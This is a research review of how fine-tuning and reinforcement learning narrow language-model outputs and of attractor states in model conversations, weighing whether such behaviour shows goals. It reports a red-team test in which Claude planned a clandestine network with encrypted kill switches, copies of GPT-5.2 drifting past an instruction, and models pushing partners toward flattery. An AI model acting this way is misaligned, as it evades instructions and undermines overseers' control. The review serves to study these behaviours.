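The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. At temperature 1, fine-tuning typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. The drop was sometimes much larger over the first few tokens, from 12 to 1.2. Fine-tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt detail did. But on science questions at temperature 0.6, the larger Llama 3 model's branching factor barely changed, from 1.31 before tuning to 1.28 after. A single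 figure for the effect of fine-tuning would therefore be misleading.

The branching factor also tended to fall as the output got longer, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Both kinds of model evidently become more certain as the context contains more of their own text, so near-certainty late in an answer is not a sign that the model has settled on a conclusion. Fine-tuning mostly lowers the initial branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

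The training stage that narrows a model's output most varies between training recipes. Yang and colleagues measured this narrowing on story writing, using models whose developers had released intermediate versions. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a third set of models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO then reduced it to 2.17. Because the reduction compounds with each token, a fall from 4.05 to 2.35 makes the effective number of ten-token continuations about 230 times smaller.

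In two of the three cases, imitating examples narrowed the models' outputs more than training on preferences did. This agrees with the evidence from text-davinci-002, which gave stock answers without RLHF.

Yang and colleagues also tried to make a base model's predictions as certain as a tuned model's without training it. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers, and whenever its prediction of the next token was uncertain, a much smaller tuned model supplied one word. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor soon dropped. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to begin with words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already write. If a few words from a tuned model are enough to make a base model's predictions this certain, that certainty does not require a goal acquired in fine-tuning.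 The experiment does not show whether the tuned model, with equally certain predictions, would reach a different conclusion.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning training

Developers train models to reason by rewarding answers that software can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Entropy often falls sharply during this training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this fall in every run where nothing counteracted it. According to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper, the researchers trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

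An equation with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relationship between test performance R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a limit of b − a at zero entropy. Estimates of the constants a and b from the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 steps with an error of about 1%.

Training makes successful actions more likely, which can reduce entropy without making the model more purposeful. The effect on entropy depends on whether those actions were already common. Suppose one of two options has a probability of 90%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the common option succeeds and training raises it to 95%, entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If the rare option succeeds and rises from 10% to 20%, entropy increases to 0.72 bits. Cui and colleagues showed that the change depends on the covariance between an action's log probability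 and its advantage (how much better it did than average). In their runs, the common actions were usually the successful ones, so the covariance was mostly positive and entropy kept falling. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of training, adds that a less varied model also explores less, so it finds fewer new successes to reinforce.

A model can be better at reaching the rewarded outcome when its entropy does not collapse. Cui and colleagues applied a KL penalty only to the tokens that contributed most to the covariance, which kept entropy more than ten times as high as in an ordinary run whose entropy had levelled off. verl's *Recipe* (2025), documentation for a training library, reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 52.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks with this penalty and 45.8 without it. The equation therefore describes training without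 entropy control.

A change in entropy does not mean that the model has learned anything about the task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Entropy rose during training when clipping, a common limit on the size of each update, was turned off.

Average entropy does not show where in the text the changes matter. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* trained Qwen3 models of three sizes using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, which tend to occur where the reasoning could branch. The remaining tokens contributed little to the gains and may have held back the two larger models. A researcher looking for signs of choice would learn more from these branching points than from the routine text between them.

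### Sharpening a base model without training it

If reasoning training only sharpened the base model, it should be possible to get the same results by sharpening that model directly. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling whole texts in proportion to p^α, where p is the text's probability under the base model and α is greater than one.

This is the same as lowering the temperature when the model chooses between single answers, but not when it writes longer texts, because temperature sharpens each token separately. Suppose there are four possible texts: one that begins with "A" and has a probability of 0.4, and three that begin with "B" and have a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, sampling whole texts gives "A" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "B" a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model chooses "A" 57% of the time. Temperature 0.5 instead squares the total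 probabilities of the first token, 0.4 and 0.6, so the model chooses "A" 31% of the time.

Sampling exactly from p^α would require scoring every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their software extends the text in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier point, uses the model to regenerate everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the old and new versions are.

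On mathematics, programming and science questions, the method nearly matched models trained with GRPO, and it sometimes outperformed them on tasks outside their training. Its outputs also stayed more varied. With many attempts per problem, it solved clearly more problems than the trained models did.

Karan and Du describe an "implicit bias towards planning" in the method, because it favours a token for what can come after it, as with "A" in the example. This effect comes from the sampling software, which tries out continuations and compares them, rather than from planning learned by the network. The software selects only for text to which the model assigns high probability. A predictor can therefore produce narrow, competent and apparently far-sighted output without any training on reward.

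Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later disputed that sharpening accounts for most of what training does. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version they trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from a difficult high-school mathematics competition, the base model answered 10.0% correctly and the trained model 19.3%. Karan and Du's method did not consistently improve the base model's score on these problems. On an easier benchmark, it raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model scored 84.4%.

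Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the score on the competition problems to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. When the researchers kept that opening but used the base model's own top choice at the disagreements, the score was only 14.7%, so picking its top choice more often explains little of the improvement. Training seems to have taught the model to choose different tokens at a few points.

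The combination of the two models was also more varied than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the loss of variety in training was therefore unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

The sampling method in this experiment may have failed for technical reasons. With long answers, it raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, so an exact sample from the sharpened distribution might have done better. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) avoided that problem by using reinforcement learning for both sides of the comparison. They trained three small models either to sharpen their own distributions or to earn a reward for the task. Sharpening was unstable and produced limited gains on mathematics, while the task reward produced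 larger and more reliable gains.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that training can add abilities. A model trained with the paper's new method solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version had solved. Both of those models also assigned low probability to the new model's solutions. Three problems is a small sample, and the base model might have solved them with more attempts.

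The 2026 results make it harder to describe a model trained to reason as the base model sampled at a lower temperature. But gaining a new ability doesn't show that the model has gained a new goal, since it may have learned the better steps as habits.

### Bursts of entropy in agents

Entropy can rise again after it collapses. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models to carry out household tasks in a text-based world and to buy products on a simulated shopping site. Entropy fell at first, then repeatedly shot up and subsided throughout training.

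Li and colleagues explain the bursts of entropy as interference between updates, although the entropy curve alone might suggest that the agents were searching for new approaches. In the first phase, the model learns the required format for its actions, so it stops producing many kinds of invalid output and entropy falls. By then, its successful and failed attempts produce similar internal activity in the network. An update that makes a failed attempt less likely therefore also makes similar successful ones less likely, and the lost probability spreads over other outputs. The attempts then become more varied and interfere with each other less, which lets training reinforce the successful ones again. As the model's outputs narrow, its attempts become similar and the cycle restarts.

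The agents' writing during the bursts supports this account. They repeated more of their own sentences and more often selected product features that were not on the page. If an attempt with these faults still succeeded, training reinforced the faults too, and some persisted after entropy had fallen. In one case, after a burst, the smallest Llama model stopped succeeding at the shopping task altogether. When Li and colleagues added a training term that made successful and failed attempts easier to tell apart internally, the same model succeeded 79.7% of the time.

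The extra variety helped training recover, but that was a side effect of a flatter distribution. An agent searching on purpose would try plausible alternatives, not made-up product features.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Entropy can also stay high when a model's reasoning no longer depends on its task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse and report it in agents trained on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks. The agents' reasoning varied from one attempt to the next, but it turned into stock text that would have suited any task equally well.

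To detect it, they split the variety of the reasoning into two parts. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning text, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The last term is the entropy of the reasoning when the input stays the same, which is what researchers usually monitor. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. An invented case with two equally common puzzles and up to four reasoning texts shows how the terms can come apart, in bits:

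| Reasoning texts the model writes | Entropy for a given puzzle | Mutual information | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B for the first puzzle, C or D for the second | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A or B for either puzzle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always A for the first puzzle, always C for the second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows template collapse. Measuring only the entropy for a given puzzle would not distinguish it from the first row, where the reasoning depends on the puzzle. The third row would look like a collapse by the same measure, even though the model responds perfectly to differences between puzzles.

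Real reasoning texts are too varied to count in this way, so Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information from the model's own probabilities. They take a batch of inputs and several reasoning texts for each. For every text, they calculate its log probability given its own input and subtract the log of its average probability across all the inputs. They divide each difference by the length of the text, so that long texts do not dominate, and average the results. A text that is equally likely under every input contributes zero. If there are eight inputs and a text is only possible under its own, its average probability is an eighth of its probability under that input, so the difference before dividing by length is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum for eight inputs.

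They also use a simpler score, the fraction of texts that are more probable given their own input than given any other. With 64 inputs, random guessing would score about 1.6%.

During training, mutual information fell well before the agents' success rate did, but entropy for a given input stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the rank correlation with success was +0.39 for one of the mutual information measures and between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy. The first correlation is only moderate, but those for entropy are weak and have the wrong sign.

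Wang and colleagues trace the problem to tasks on which all of a model's attempts earn similar rewards. Similar rewards give little information about which attempt was better, so the KL penalty and any entropy bonus dominate the update, and both push the model the same way whatever the input. When they left such tasks out of each update, the peak success rate of a small Qwen model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose from 12.9% to 28.9%.

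Low mutual information between the puzzle and the model's reasoning is evidence against purposeful reasoning, because a model that would reason the same way about any puzzle cannot be working out how to solve this one. Its actions could still depend on the puzzle, since the measure covers only the reasoning before each action. High mutual information is much weaker evidence for purposeful reasoning, because a model that began by copying out the puzzle would score close to the maximum even if it then made the same move every time.

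## Experiments on attractor states

Measuring entropy does not show whether a text would return to its usual course after an interruption, as text-davinci-002's essays about bugs did after janus edited them. Researchers have since found this kind of return in many other settings, including some where nobody suspects the model of pursuing a goal.

### Repetition loops

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, using only next-token prediction. They gave it part of an article about a lunar crater and always took the most likely next token. The model soon wrote that the South Crater was on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence over and over. Immediate repetitions of a whole sentence made up only about 0.02% of the human-written text it was trained on.

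To see how a loop starts, the researchers put copies of a sentence into the prompt and measured how likely the model was to write it again. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. Repeating strings of random tokens also had this effect, but it was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. A model that always picks the most likely token writes such sentences, so it is especially prone to loops.

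In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repetition has a similar effect on speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested models that can listen and talk at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

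How long a loop lasts depends on the level at which the probability of the repeated tokens stops rising. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the model writes another full copy 82% of the time, so the loop lasts five or six sentences on average. At 0.999 per token, it lasts about 50 sentences. At temperature 0, it never ends as long as the repeated token is always the most likely one.

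Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has learned copying as a shortcut, since names and set phrases recur in ordinary text. More capable models seem to loop less. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that loops were common in open reasoning models at low temperature, but that larger models tended to loop less. Small models trained to imitate a larger one looped a lot even when the larger one rarely did. The researchers attribute this to errors in learning. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes earlier work in which models, again mostly smaller ones, fell back on repetition when they were uncertain what to write next. If models were pursuing loops, one would expect the more capable models to be better at reaching them.

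Base models can get stuck in loops, so they have attractors of some kind, although janus found none like the ending of the bug essays. A loop's content depends on how the text began.

### Two-step cycles

Language models can keep returning to earlier wording even when asked for something new. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one from two rounds before. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrote in the seventh round that the filibuster in the US Senate "serves as a safeguard", in the eighth that it "acts as a protection", and in the ninth that it "serves as a safeguard" again.

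The researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier using edit distance, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones. The score is one minus the average distance. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 on English sentences, and Llama 3 70B had the weakest cycle at 0.60. An ordinary paraphrase had a distance of 0.68 from its source, which would give a score of 0.32.

The two-step cycle arises because a paraphrase has to differ from its input while keeping the meaning. If B is the model's most likely rewording of A, and A is its most likely rewording of B, the text will alternate between them. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version, so that the new one had to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

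The cycles are hard to disrupt. They persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts or rotated among four models. Raising the temperature made successive versions less alike, but the cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense. When the researchers edited 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

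The cycles were stable partly because the software generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Even so, these cycles withstood more kinds of disturbance than janus tried on the bug essays. The model cannot have planned them, because each round is a separate run that receives only the text to be reworded, with no information about the round number or earlier rounds.

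### Drifting to a wedding

A text can also reach one outcome almost every time because that outcome is easy to enter and hard to leave. Suppose that each new sentence of a story has a 2% chance of turning to a wedding, and that a story never leaves a wedding. The chance of avoiding weddings for 200 sentences is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, so 98% of 200-sentence stories end at a wedding. Half of all the stories reach one within 35 sentences. In mathematics, a state that a process can enter but not leave is called an absorbing state.

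No step in this process involves looking ahead, but the process would still recover from interference. If an editor cut the wedding and let the story continue, another wedding would turn up after 50 sentences on average. The story can also leave this state and still spend most of its time there. If a story at a wedding has a 0.1% chance per sentence of leaving, it will spend 95% of its time at weddings in the long run. If the chance is 1%, it will spend two-thirds of its time there.

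Limiting a story's length would show whether it is drifting towards a wedding or being steered there. With ten sentences left, a drifting story has an 18% chance of reaching a wedding, the same as in any other ten sentences. An author who wanted a wedding and knew the limit would hurry to reach one. Blocking the usual route to a wedding, or making it harder to take, would also help distinguish drifting from steering.

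### Chains of learners

The endpoint of a drifting process can still reveal something about the system. Psychologists have studied this with iterated learning, in which each person learns from examples the previous person produced. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule converges on their prior, meaning their beliefs before seeing any examples.

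Suppose that a verb has a regular and an irregular past tense. Each learner starts out 80% confident that the regular form is correct, hears one example from the previous speaker, updates by Bayes' rule, and adopts each form with the resulting probability. Speakers use the form they have not adopted 10% of the time. If the first speaker has adopted the irregular form, the probability that the second also adopts it is 63%. This falls to 43% for the third speaker and 23% for the sixth, then settles at 20%, the probability that learners gave the irregular form before hearing any examples. If the first speaker had adopted the regular form, the probability of adopting the irregular form would rise towards the same 20%.

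In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran such chains with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned a base model on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 more, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on those, continuing for ten generations. One set of chains started from ordinary text and another from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar.

Guo and colleagues' measures included how consistently LLaMA-2 gave similar structures to sentences with similar meanings. In chains that began with ordinary text, this consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. In chains that began with regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. They see the similar final values as consistent with convergence on a shared prior. However, the measure was still falling in the last few generations, so the chains may not have settled. They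 also describe the match with the theorem as a structural correspondence, because fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating.

Rare forms disappeared first. The models began to write "wringed" instead of "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The selection of passages for the next round of training affected the structural measure. It ended at 0.48 when another model scored the passages on tests such as answering questions from them and only the best 70% were kept, compared with 0.33 when a random 70% were kept.

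Two copies of a model in conversation form a similar chain, because each reply builds on the last. Their weights do not change, but their shared biases about how conversations go can still come to dominate as the conversation moves further from the original prompt. The verb learners were not trying to make the regular form prevail, and a model whose conversations always end the same way may not be trying to reach that ending either.

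### The Grace Hopper experiment

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) describes a later counterpart to Janus's experiment with edited text. Mohammadi gave the prompt "Grace Hopper was" to Meta's Llama 2 base model and its chat version, then converted the continuations into embeddings. The chat model's embeddings fell into four separate clusters, while the base model's were spread out.

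Mohammadi then took the first sentence of one of the chat model's usual biographies, which gave Hopper's date and place of birth, and added the words "She was not". The chat model generated a continuation in which she was not 9 but "actually 114 years old" when she died in 1992, then returned to its usual account of her career. The first few tokens after the added words had low probabilities, and the probabilities rose again once the model returned to that account.

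This reminded Mohammadi, as it had janus, of a goal-directed agent that had already decided what to say. Mohammadi reports that the base model had no similar attractors even at low temperature, but gives an example only for the chat model. The chat model had gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison cannot show which of them was responsible for the attractors.

As with the bug essays, the recovery is weak evidence of a goal, because the altered prompt left the subject and the usual opening in place. A writer set on the usual biography could easily have worked in "She was not", for example by saying that she was not satisfied with programming in machine code. The model instead recovered by giving an absurd age that contradicted the dates in its own text, which looks more like chance than a search for a way to continue the biography.

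### Spiritual bliss

The best-known attractor state in a language model appeared in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic connected the copies and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", according to the model's 2025 system card, a document describing the developer's tests of the model. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages to represent silence.

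In 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it emerged without intentional training.

Claude also reached the bliss state in automated behavioural tests, even though another model acting as an auditor had given it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. In one, the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking behaviour. Claude began by planning a clandestine network with encrypted kill switches and ended by writing short lines about a gateless gate.

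A variation on the free conversations is more informative about goals. The copies could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage.

### Amplification, character or preference

Scott Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, explains the state as a small bias that repetition amplifies. He compares it to asking ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce the result, hundreds of times. The series ended in monstrous caricatures of Black people, regardless of who was in the original image. Alexander suggests that the model has a slight tendency to make images more diverse, which is invisible in one copy but accumulates over many. He thinks Claude has a similarly slight tendency to talk like a hippie. If a tendency grew by 10% with every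 reply, it would be more than 100 times as strong after 50 replies.

If this account is right, the state should appear late in conversations, other models should end up wherever their own small biases lead, and new material from outside should keep the state from appearing. In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, Bowman said that Alexander's explanation felt "about right". He had found that prompts steering the conversation elsewhere prevented the state. But if the models were simply told to talk about a subject, they would reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and then go on to bliss.

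Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that a self-reinforcing process should become more and more manic, whereas these conversations calm down. Fish agreed that simply extending a trend would not predict the change from philosophy to mania to near silence. He was also surprised that one of Claude's many tendencies dominated so consistently. Amplification could still explain the quiet ending if the process amplifies agreement. Two speakers who agree about everything have less and less to say, but in a conversation of fixed length they have to keep replying. The early exits fit this explanation, since when the copies could end the conversation, they did so soon after thanking each other.

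*The Void*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, starts instead from the claim that developers never fully defined the assistant character they trained the model to play. On this view, the model fills the gap with whatever its training text suggests about such a character, including science fiction about AI. This is compatible with amplification, since it explains where a bias might come from. If it is right, the end state should also change when the prompt or the training text describes the character differently, and a detailed role should help keep the model away from bliss. The 13% figure shows that a role does not always prevent bliss over 50 turns, although nearly all the free conversations went at least part of the way to it.

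Fish thinks one can take the role-playing view too far. He said that if a character is robust and predicts what the system does in many settings, the character itself might plausibly be an agent.

The third possibility is that the models like the state. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online post that compares explanations, describes how this could happen. Claude can't act on its usual preferences, such as helping users, when no user is present, so the copies might turn to whatever else satisfies them most. The post rates this as less likely than an explanation based on conversational dynamics, in which each turn makes the exchange simpler, more self-referential, more confident or harder to contradict. The explanation it favours least is that the state is a kind of breakdown, for instance because identical copies lose track of which one is speaking. If that confusion were the cause,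 models that can easily tell themselves apart should show less bliss.

A commenter argued for the preference explanation, citing another Anthropic test in which Claude read transcripts of the conversations, described them as positive and concluded that they should continue. The author replied that describing a state as joyful is different from steering towards it. Claude would probably describe many other states that way too.

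If Claude preferred bliss, it should consistently choose it when given the choice, but other evidence suggests that it does not. The same system card reports that when Anthropic asked Claude to choose between pairs of tasks, Claude strongly avoided harmful tasks and liked being free to choose its own, but had no consistent preference for any topic. One of its highest-rated tasks was writing a guide to building a cheap water filter. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* asks why the copies did not do something like that if they were satisfying their preferences.

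### Debates between different models

Testing whether one model's attractor affects another model requires conversations between different models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of the same model and others between different models. One participant supported a proposition and the other opposed it. The researchers converted each message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that what remained mostly reflected how the models talked.

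When models debated copies of themselves, different models' conversations started out alike and then moved towards separate regions. Ko and Geiping measured this with a basin separation score, which is the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final messages. They treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

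That threshold is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore cannot be lower than 1, and two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. The researchers' checks provide better evidence. Selected models returned to similar regions when the researchers repeated the debates with different random seeds, and the models still separated when none of them had to take a side.

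In debates between different models, each model usually moved part of the way towards where its partner would have ended up alone. Ko and Geiping measured this on a scale where 0 means that a model finished level with its own usual endpoint and 1 means that it finished level with its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, at 0.266 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 0.665. In a separate comparison, every partner moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it, although the difference was tiny with Qwen 3.5.

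GPT-4.1 nano's figure is less certain because the model appears in only one of the 17 pairings listed, with another small OpenAI model. The models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's usual endpoint. These movements averaged about 0.8 on the same scale, which is more than most of the movements towards the partner.

Some of the influence was visible in the text. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and models debating Haiku began to do so more often. Some models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, made their partners use more flattery.

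Haiku could resist without being determined, because a model whose style depends little on its context would also change little and draw its partners towards its own style. The positions that the models defended are more relevant to goals, because the prompt had given each model something to achieve. Ko and Geiping had the models fill in a questionnaire about their own stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality whichever side they had to argue, and GPT models that had to oppose a proposition sometimes came to support it, so the conversation influenced these models more than their original aim did. Grok 4.1 kept a strong stance throughout.

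### Catalogues of attractors

Two catalogues from 2026 suggest that different models settle into different kinds of conversation, which is evidence against the idea that conversation makes every model simpler or more agreeable in the same way. According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that can talk about anything tend to start engineering. In one conversation they revised successive versions of a "Growth Contract", and each asked the other for details that neither could supply. Copies of Grok ended up producing strings of invented cosmic jargon.

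The same post examined OLMo, an open model, at different stages of its training. Versions from the middle of supervised fine-tuning got stuck sending the same paragraphs back and forth. Preference training made the conversations more varied, and late in reinforcement learning many of them ended in meditative language or repeated goodbyes. A model's attractors can evidently change a great deal between stages of training, and the most rigid ones here came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples.

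*Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) looked for several attractors within one model. Bricknell gave 1,000 long conversations between people and chatbots to DeepSeek-V3, and after each one asked it to describe the part of itself that felt "most alive". The answers formed five clusters. A simple statistical model could partly predict an answer's cluster from the conversation, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the clusters was sensual.

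A commenter suggested that the unusual question might have created the clusters, and proposed testing this with a very different question. Calling the clusters attractors is also premature, because Bricknell did not disturb the model to see whether it would return to the same cluster. The model may have given five kinds of answer only because the preceding text differed.

*Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reports that pairs of models usually lock into one increasingly grandiose style. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 elaborated endlessly on "cosmic comedy". The post contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to resist settling into one style. A model that detects a loop and leaves it is adapting to its situation, which the paraphrasing models could not do.

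### Blocked routes and accepted costs

The catalogue that includes GPT-5.2 also describes an attempt to block that model's attractor. Two copies talked under a system prompt with an instruction to avoid their usual habit of designing systems. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a full branching decision procedure. When the prompt also included an instruction to talk about climbing, they did so, but ended up analysing climbing failures much as they would analyse faults in a protocol.

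This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a model getting around an obstacle. A goal of designing systems would explain it, but so would a habit that the instruction suppressed only temporarily. As in the repetition loops, each technical message makes the next one more likely, while the instruction stays the same length and gets further back in the conversation. Repeating the instruction every few turns could distinguish the two explanations. A habit should then stay suppressed, whereas a model with that goal might turn to a kind of system design that the instruction did not mention.

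Entering the bliss state in Anthropic's task-based tests could count as a sacrifice if Claude abandoned unfinished work to reach it. If the auditor had already finished with the task, Claude gave up nothing. The debaters who dropped their assigned positions did give something up, but they could not have reached the same state by giving up less, so their behaviour does not show that they were willing to make a sacrifice for it.

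The early exits are evidence against a preference for bliss, but at turn seven the copies may not have known what usually happens by turn 30, and they could not steer towards a state they did not expect. A fairer test would describe the later stages to them before offering the exit. Some pairs could also be given a useful task to finish by turn 20, and others a limit of ten turns. Copies that wanted bliss would stay until they reached it, neglect the task if they had to, and move towards it faster under the ten-turn limit, whereas copies that were drifting would leave at about the usual time and get no further than usual in ten turns.

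## Whether predictable text serves planning

Plans depend on the planner's own later behaviour. There is little point in buying flour for a cake you probably won't bake. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It is the best argument for linking narrow output to agency. A model with varied output cannot reliably predict what it will write next. If fine-tuning teaches a model to work towards a goal over a long answer, it may also have to make the rest of the answer predictable to the model itself.

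### Relying on one's own next words

Li and colleagues put the argument in terms of the Bellman equation, which gives the value V of a situation s to an agent that acts as well as possible:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Here R is the immediate reward for action a, P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. If every action led to the same situations with the same probabilities, planning would be pointless, and the agent could do no better than take the largest immediate reward. An agent that can freely choose its next situation does at least as well as one whose next situation depends partly on chance. In a language model, much of this randomness comes from its own sampling.

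Suppose a plain answer scores 0.5, while a riddle scores 1 if the model reaches the punchline and 0 if it doesn't. The model should start a riddle only if it can finish more than half of them. The risk of failure grows with length, since each additional token could derail the text. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models return to familiar, high-scoring passages to limit this risk. They expect some trade-off between acting and predicting to remain under better training methods, at least for a model of fixed size.

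Planning does require some predictability, but the riddler only needs to know that a punchline will come, and many different wordings would work equally well. Planning therefore calls for low outcome entropy but gives no particular reason to repeat whole sentences word for word. Predictability also does not imply planning, since a model that always answers 97 is completely predictable but has nothing to plan.

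### Worse at predicting other people's text

Li and colleagues first compared how well the base models Llama 2 and OLMo and their RLHF-trained versions predict ordinary text. They used nine collections, including Wikipedia, recent BBC news and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF models predicted worse on all nine, even on the conversations, which resemble what developers tune them to write. They still predicted worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection.

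Sharpening alone would not explain this. In another test, the models had to guess the last word of a story passage. The average number of wrong tokens that the largest Llama 2 ranked above the right one rose from 6.2 before tuning to 8.6 after it, whereas a lower temperature would have left the ranking unchanged.

On their own text, the tuned models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. The tuned models were much less certain on human text, where they gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

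Li and colleagues conclude that a tuned model stays within a region of confidence once it has started writing. That may be right, but any predictor trained on a narrow range of text should be confident inside that range and unsure outside it, whether or not it plans. Growing certainty can also make answers consistent without a plan, and Yang and colleagues use it to explain why models that reason at length give more stable answers. A model that has become worse at prediction has not necessarily started to plan, since a few days of training on gibberish would also make its predictions worse.

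### Anchor spans

The evidence for plans comes from comparing many answers to the same question. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, such as one asking for the main differences between Python and JavaScript. They aligned the answers with MAFFT, software that biologists use to match stretches of DNA and proteins, because it can handle insertions and deletions. They then looked for anchor spans, which are passages of at least 30 characters that appear at the same aligned position in at least a fifth of the answers.

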